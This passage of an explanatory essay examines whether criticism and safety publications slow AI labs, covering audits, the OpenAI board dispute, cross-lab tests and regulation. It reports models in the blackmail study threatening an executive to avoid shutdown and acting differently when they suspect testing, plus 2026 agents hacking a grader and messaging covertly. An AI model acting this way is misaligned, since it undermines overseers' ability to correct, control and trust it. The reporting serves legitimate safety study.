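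A single case can't show whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly if the researchers had never planned to publish, but ordinary software offers many more cases. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus to study how long companies took to repair flaws in their products. Once a flaw became public, the company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment as it had been before.

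Suppose a company has a 1% chance each day of releasing a repair while a flaw is secret. Half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would be closed within about 27 days, around six weeks sooner. The 1% is invented, but the 2.5-to-1 ratio comes from the study.

The result supports the claim that publicity speeds up repairs, with some reservations. The study was not randomised, so the publicised flaws may have differed from the secret ones in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Programmers can also often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas a model's unwanted behaviour may need new training to correct and may return in another form. The researchers measured how fast companies released repairs, but not whether the work delayed the next product, so the study gives little reason to expect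 slower development.

### Companies named and companies left out

Evidence closer to AI comes from two audits of facial-analysis software, which compare companies that researchers had criticised by name with companies they had not criticised. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing.

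In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
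| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

In August 2018, the three named companies had an average error rate of about 7.5% on darker-skinned women, compared with 27% for the other two. All three had released new versions since the first audit, and each had improved most on the group it had done worst on. This is some of the best evidence that naming a company changes what it does.

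The evidence from the second audit is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first audit, so they might have improved by just as much from a worse start. The companies named in the first audit also knew which test they had failed and could prepare for it. IBM's error rate was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's, which suggests that publicity alone doesn't determine how much a company improves. Amazon rejected the second audit in early 2019, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face and that the researchers had not used the latest version of its product.

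The audits contain no evidence that anyone slowed down. The companies redirected some effort to a group they had neglected, and their products became more accurate overall, so the repair also improved capability.

### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

A well-known dispute over criticism of an AI company began with one of its own directors, Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2023, CSET published "Decoding Intentions", which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. "Decoding Intentions" is mostly about how governments and companies can make their intentions for AI believable. It examines costly signals, which CSET's summary defines as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. A public promise to test a model is one example.

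In a case study on companies that build language models, the authors wrote that researchers had welcomed OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, but that the card had done less to persuade other people that OpenAI was committed to safety. They blamed the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had made competitors hurry. Google had set up a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something comparable, and the authors credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

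Toner and her co-authors had not tested any model, and most of what they wrote about OpenAI was already public. The paper caused trouble mainly because Toner sat on OpenAI's board.

Sam Altman's complaint was that the paper could harm OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how the company collected data. According to *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Altman called Toner and told her that the paper "could cause problems". He then emailed colleagues to say that he had reprimanded her. He wrote that "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", as quoted in The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). A person who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report ran in The Star as *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), said the worry was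 that regulators might take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems.

The harm Altman is known to have alleged from the paper was legal and reputational. He is not reported to have said that the paper would slow OpenAI's research or help Anthropic catch up, though he may have thought so, since investigations take time and only parts of his email are public. So the dispute is poor evidence that criticism makes a laboratory lose its lead.

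The dispute that followed was more about honesty than about the paper's argument. Altman spoke to other directors about removing Toner and, according to several people who talked to Bloomberg, misrepresented what their colleagues thought. He allegedly told some of them that another director, Tasha McCauley, had said Toner had to go. McCauley called this "absolutely false", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. OpenAI said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reported Toner's claim that Altman had lied to directors to push her off the board when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

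Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board, wanted Altman removed but also thought Toner had made a mistake by publishing the article. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said that at one point he had supported removing her. He remembered the praise for Anthropic but not what the criticism of OpenAI had been. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he wrote the other directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

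The board voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and on 21 November the two sides agreed on his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

The crisis could have slowed OpenAI much more than it did. Customers were thinking of switching, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's staff. For about two days, OpenAI's interim chief executive was Emmett Shear, who had argued for developing AI slowly. Sutskever testified that Anthropic and OpenAI's board briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they could have continued much of the same work there. OpenAI lost a few days of normal work, and there is no sign of a lasting effect on its models.

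The directors did not dismiss Altman to slow AI down, either. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, blamed a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That summary is OpenAI's own, but the directors' later statements are consistent with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was about Altman's resistance to oversight and his dishonesty.

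The paper was one of several causes of a crisis that nearly broke up OpenAI, but it had no effect that outsiders can detect on the company's safety practices or speed. Its clearest result was that the board lost a director who had been willing to criticise the company in public.

### Employees as critics

Ordinary employees had more to lose than an unpaid director. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Hetzner reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, gave up his shares so that he could speak freely. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed. The publicity led OpenAI to tell former employees within days that it would not enforce the clause.

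It did less for the safety work itself. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned that month. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had not received the resources OpenAI had promised. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his criticism. So his criticism did not slow OpenAI, though his move may have helped Anthropic, a rival.

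Staff can also criticise a competitor. On 9 July 2025, Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He objected that outsiders could not tell what safety testing xAI had done, and criticised it for offering animated companions that might encourage emotional dependence. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also complained about the missing system card.

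xAI had an easy answer available, because its critics' employers had been inconsistent too. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model. A target can point to such lapses whether or not the criticism is right.

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 with some safety results. Criticism from Barak and Marks may have hastened this, but many other people had also complained, and at the end of July xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice, which requires this kind of reporting. xAI added documentation but kept Grok 4 on sale throughout, and it released a faster version in September.

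### Two laboratories test each other

Barak could see only what xAI chose to show. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by testing each other's models. Each gave the other access and relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their findings on 27 August.

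Each company reported some results that favoured its rival's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its tests. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with requests such as planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI gave Claude questions designed to lead a model to make up facts. Claude declined to answer up to 70% of them, which kept its errors down but made it less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often. In other tests, Claude followed its developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but it resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3.

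This mixture of praise and blame makes the findings easier to trust than those of a one-sided attack. Each company knew the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to be fair but may also have made them gentler than an independent tester would have been.

The tests don't appear to have delayed any release. They took place in June and early July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, before anyone outside the two companies had read the results, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 the same week. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was better on several of the problems the tests had examined, including invented facts and excessive agreement with users. Anthropic's findings could have influenced that work only slightly, because the model was nearly finished by then.

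Joint tests like this one also depend on each laboratory's consent, so a laboratory that wants to avoid criticism can refuse to take part or end the exercise at any time. Around the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety testing, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

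### The blackmail study

Anthropic had tested competitors' models without an arrangement of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright, Caleb Larson and colleagues. The study criticised Anthropic's own models as well as its rivals'. In May 2025, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. To find out whether other companies' models would do the same, the researchers tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

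In the main experiment, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to pursue a goal. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model could write out its reasoning and send emails without approval. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted the runs in which it threatened to expose the affair.

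Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the situation, so the researchers wrote a simpler version for them and found blackmail rates of 9% and 1%. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction could be enough to produce blackmail. With neither present, the models did not blackmail anyone. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

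David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the researchers had kept changing the prompt until they got the result they wanted. He also accused Anthropic of frightening governments into rules that would favour it. The facts behind his objection were not in dispute, since Lynch himself had said that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail.

The objection is a good one against anyone who reads 96% as the chance that Claude will blackmail its user. If researchers search through hundreds of situations and report the one that works, the rate in that situation is almost no evidence of how often the behaviour will occur. The objection is weaker against the claim that the behaviour is possible, since a single genuine case would establish that. It also applies less to the rivals' models, because the researchers adjusted the scenario to Claude and then gave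 largely the same scenario to the others, many of which behaved the same way. If anything, this method was biased against Anthropic's own model, which makes it hard to see the study as an attack on competitors.

The researchers acknowledged serious limits. The scenario was artificial and left the model few options besides blackmail and failure. It also put the important facts close together, so a model might have treated the affair as a hint it was supposed to use. The researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use. Some models may also have realised they were being tested. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. That could mean the model behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real, although its statements may not reflect what it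 believed.

No laboratory announced a pause in response, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all released new models within about two months. Unlike in 2026, the companies had no real victim to notify and no intruding agent to contain. The study did lead to more testing, because Anthropic released the study's code and kept using its scenarios. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in those scenarios. But the model was also better at recognising tests, so Anthropic could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

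## Whether criticism slows development through governments, investors and the public

After the blackmail study, each laboratory decided for itself what to do about its own model. Governments can take that decision away from a laboratory by passing a law, and investors can do so by refusing to pay for more computing power. A law can also apply to every laboratory, so a company doesn't lose ground to its rivals by obeying it. In 2026, news of rogue agents reached governments, investors and voters. It led to investigations, voluntary promises and draft laws, but by early December no American law limited how fast a company could train its models.

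### Who can stop what, and how quickly

| Group | What it can stop | How long it takes | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and public | Nothing directly, but it can embarrass companies and vote | Days for publicity, up to years for an election | Made AI an issue in the midterm elections |
| Customers and job candidates | Income and hiring | Weeks to months | No known effect on training |
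| Investors | Money for computing power | A day for a share price, months for a round of funding | Bid up Anthropic's shares on the day it announced a delay |
| State and congressional investigators | Little directly, but they can demand documents, and states can sue | Months to years | Opened inquiries into OpenAI |
| The White House | Little without new laws, but it can press companies to make promises | Weeks | Arranged a voluntary review and a voluntary accord |
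| Congress | Training, release or both | Often years | Drafted bills |

Congress has the most power of these groups and is usually the slowest to use it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. If a law took two years to pass and the best models kept gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would gain 28 points in that time, more than the gap of about 24 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A law that dealt only with the fault that prompted it would probably be out of date, so legislators have to write rules for models that don't exist yet.

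Customers and job candidates can act sooner. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He claimed that those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice afterwards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to get hired. This pressure probably spreads safeguards more than it slows training, because candidates can ask about a safety practice but can't see a training schedule.

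### The pacing letter

About a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier laboratories published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

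Zvi thinks, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that this modest request helped the letter attract more than 1,200 signatures. People could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Danny Sawyer of Google also signed, although he thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

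Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the letter. The letter doesn't mention the incident, and its organisers probably needed more than a week to gather support across competing companies. The disclosure may still have attracted signatures and press attention.

There is better evidence that the incident influenced Sam Altman. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman connected the escaped models with long-term questions about how companies should handle the new rate of progress. He said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

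Published research also influenced at least one signatory, Dawn Song of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley. Song cited results from CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face.

### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September. He wrote on X on the 8th that both companies were "gambling with our lives". NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that his posts drew many responses from other researchers and lawmakers in both parties.

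Coxon told NPR that he was worried because he had seen how quickly the systems were improving while nobody knew how to control them safely. He described the Hugging Face attack as a warning that had made an agreement between American laboratories more feasible. The disclosure therefore affected his view of whether an agreement was possible, but he did not give it as his reason for leaving.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower growth in capabilities. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and by the Hugging Face incident. He didn't list Coxon's resignation as a reason, so the timing is the only evidence that the resignation prompted the essay.

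Amodei has said that the incident influenced him. That influence depended on publication, because he ran a competing company and could not inspect OpenAI's records. He described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective, linking to METR's report, and mentioned their attempt to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI had at first suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to cheat and that most of the attackers were trying to get the grader's source code, as NPR explained.

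Amodei also treated the incident as evidence about the whole industry, writing that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. The argument for a general slowdown depends on treating the incident this way.

The immediate results were smaller than this suggests. Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. This is presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

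Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. After the November essay, Zvi wrote that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, embedded evaluators slow training only if someone acts on what they find.

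### Investigations and a voluntary accord

By 12 September, more than 15 states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had announced his own, according to NPR. The disclosures clearly led to the state investigations, since the states are investigating the attack itself. Hawley's announcement came two days after Coxon's posts, but NPR did not report that the posts had prompted it.

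Investigations can take up a company's time and money, and a state can take it to court. None of these investigators is reported to have ordered OpenAI to stop training. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were its own decisions, though managers may have hoped that a pause would satisfy investigators.

Investigators also can't respond to incidents they never hear about. California requires companies to report critical AI incidents, but NPR noted that the threshold for reporting is high. Outside researchers found that another group of agents, probably OpenAI's, had been using a German website as a message board since May. The researchers wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about the activity and never disclosed it. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, complained that outsiders were relying on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, but that developers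 were doing neither.

President Trump preferred voluntary measures. In June, before the July attack, he signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covered internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

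The accord came 17 days after Amodei's September essay, and Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither the timing nor the similarity shows that the essay caused the accord. He also doubted that voluntary promises were enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he warned that a single company breaking its commitments could put the public at risk.

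### The laws Amodei proposed in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined federal legislation with five parts.

1. Companies would assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies.
3. Embedded evaluators would check what companies do.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new frontier model to improve later ones.
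5. The law would allow a block on training or using a model if its capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The waiting period and the power to block training could directly limit the pace of development. How much the wait would slow a laboratory depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a new model would let a laboratory do research 20% faster. During a 90-day wait, the laboratory would use its old model to do work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so it would lose 15 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the laboratory would lose 45 days.

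The rule would therefore slow a laboratory most when AI was speeding up its research most. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that regulators could extend the wait under his proposal, and that Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. At a 20% gain in research speed, a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back by little more than two days.

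Some critics thought the proposals were too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi supported risk reports and audits but asked what would stop an unwilling company from treating them as paperwork.

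Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They argued that a regulator who approves models one at a time could therefore officially approve dangerous development. If they are right, a law could add paperwork and delay without making the models much safer.

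None of these proposals was close to becoming law. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) wrote that AI legislation had largely stalled but might advance once Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Voters had signalled in the midterms that they were "unhappy about AI". But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override him.

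The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them from attack and report serious incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. American companies and politicians complain that the Act delays Europeans' access to new models. That delay affects releases in one market, and the Act's duties do not cap how fast a company can train. US export controls restrict the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, but the government did not introduce them in response to the summer's disclosures.

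### What lawmakers got from Google

Legislators can also pressure a company without passing a law. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document much like a system card. The year before, Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

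In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The activist group PauseAI published the letter. The lawmakers wanted Google to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, even if Google called it a preview. They also asked for the names of all outside testers and the dates of their tests.

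The longer report appeared two months before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. Earlier complaints might have, although Google had said in May that it planned a fuller report for the final version. The clearest change after the letter was minor. Google's reply said that AISI had tested the model, which the lawmakers had complained Google would not confirm. Google otherwise defended its record, and Nolan reported no promise to adopt the timetable or the definition.

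The dispute did not visibly slow Google. The model was already available when the criticism began, and Google only had to write documents to answer it. The lawmakers' main demand could have delayed later releases slightly if Google had accepted it, because each model would have had to wait for its report.

### Investors

Investors could slow a laboratory more directly, because training depends on their money. NPR reported in September that OpenAI had delayed its initial public offering until 2027, and that Altman had cited safety concerns. The delay postponed one source of money, but OpenAI made that decision itself and could still raise money privately.

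Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, rose on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay to the company's next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, compared with an IPO price of $83. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, reported about 9%, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported 5%, perhaps because the reporters checked at different times.

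The rise is weak evidence against the idea that investors automatically punish a laboratory for slowing down. The prospectus had already mentioned the delay, so careful investors knew about it before they bought shares. Prices had also been volatile since trading began, and the essay contained much else. Investors might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

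### The charge that warnings are meant to shut out competitors

Some people reject the warnings because of who makes them. In October 2025, Sacks, who criticised the blackmail study on similar grounds, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, repeated the accusation after Amodei's September essay.

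Analysts quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times agreed with him. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners were calling for a slowdown to turn a short-term lead into a lasting barrier. Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies could absorb the cost of testing and audits more easily than newcomers. For example, a $50 million compliance bill would take 0.1% of the income of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the income of one that earns $100 million.

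One reply is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for many years, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. Another reply is that Amodei, according to Lawfare, has repeatedly argued that the law should place fewer burdens on companies that are not working at the frontier. That answers Liu's point for a small start-up, but not for a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier or a Chinese laboratory that is nearly there.

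The companies' lobbying suggests a different kind of capture, in which they seek weak rules to protect themselves from stronger ones. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would override state laws on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified this override much more fully than how safety would be measured or who would measure it. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October, according to Common Dreams. The draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

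In his November essay, however, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they had obeyed the rules. Bullock called it "a very good essay" but predicted that Anthropic would go on opposing strong laws. The company could prove him wrong by supporting a bill that contains Amodei's proposals.

Bullock's evidence doesn't support Sacks's version of the charge, because a company that wants strict rules to keep competitors out would not back a bill that weakens the government's power to block models.

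### The charge that talk of slowing is marketing

Other critics think the companies don't really intend to slow down. In June 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic both filed preliminary papers for an IPO, the AI critic Gary Marcus told a reporter that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public backlash. Daily Sabah, which carried the remark, noted that both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. Zhang made a related point in September, when Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion. He said that if the company's income grew more slowly than investors hoped, it could present this as responsible leadership.

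The companies' behaviour gives this charge some support. Both kept releasing frontier models after September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) pointed out. The companies replied that they meant to moderate the pace and had never promised to stop.

OpenAI postponed its IPO, which counts against the idea that it timed its warnings to sell shares, although it may have had other reasons for waiting. A marketing motive also can't easily explain why OpenAI would admit that its agents had hacked other businesses, which brought it more than 15 state investigations. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, so OpenAI was not entirely free to keep quiet.

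Several people think the companies have mixed motives for asking for pacing. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies had "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". She found it suspicious that they were asking just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, also thought many of the views were genuine, but he warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

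### Whether a mixed motive matters

People's motives don't determine whether a finding is true. Whatever Amodei hoped to gain by citing METR's report, people can use records to check its count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face also had its own evidence of the break-in.

A claim that readers have to take on trust can be less persuasive when its source has a motive to make it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some danger is real. An independent tester would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A warning from that tester should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. Now suppose a company that profits from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to only 60%.

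A company's motive matters more for its forecasts than for its reports of what has happened. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Nobody can check that yet, so readers must rely partly on his judgement, and his company's interests are a reason for caution. A motive can also affect which true findings a company publishes, since an accident might support stricter rules than the company wants.

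Legislators who already oppose regulation can accuse a frontier laboratory of self-interest to dismiss its well-supported findings as well as its doubtful forecasts. That accusation is harder to make against METR or a company that the agents attacked, since neither was selling shares in a frontier laboratory. A laboratory that wants its findings to lead to a law would therefore benefit from letting outsiders check them and publish the results.

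## How safety publications can speed development up

When a laboratory publishes something to persuade legislators, rival laboratories can read it too, and some of it may help them build more capable models. A safety paper may contain a method that makes models more useful as well as better behaved. A warning may draw attention to how powerful a model is. Once a paper explains a fault, engineers may fix it, which makes the product easier to sell.

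### How a safety method became part of chatbots

The usual example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for training models on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The work was partly motivated by safety, because a model trained on a badly chosen formula may score well without doing what its designers want. It was also meant to make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks, since many, such as scrambling an egg, have no obvious formula.

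The method has four steps, which repeat.

1. The model attempts a task. In 2017 this meant playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its attempts, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to earn high scores, and its new attempts supply more clips.

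If the reward model scores two clips *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). A clip that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score attempts that nobody has watched, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the model being trained did. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

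OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned to predict text and often failed to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. To make InstructGPT, it trained GPT-3 first to imitate the good answers and then, with a reward model, to produce answers that people would rank highly. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

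The team presented this as alignment research but also made a commercial case for it, arguing that, for OpenAI's customers, spending on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. However, the training made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tests, and the team had to change the method to recover most of the loss. If RLHF sped up the frontier at this stage, it probably did so more by making models worth paying for than by making them more capable.

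ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said at the launch that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with extra training data in which people wrote both sides of a conversation. In a demonstration the day before the launch, OpenAI pitched ChatGPT as an incremental update, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Two months after the launch, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, by one bank's estimate.

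### Days, weeks or months

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, defended his part in this in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to try the simple method before they could study how it fails and develop better ones. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

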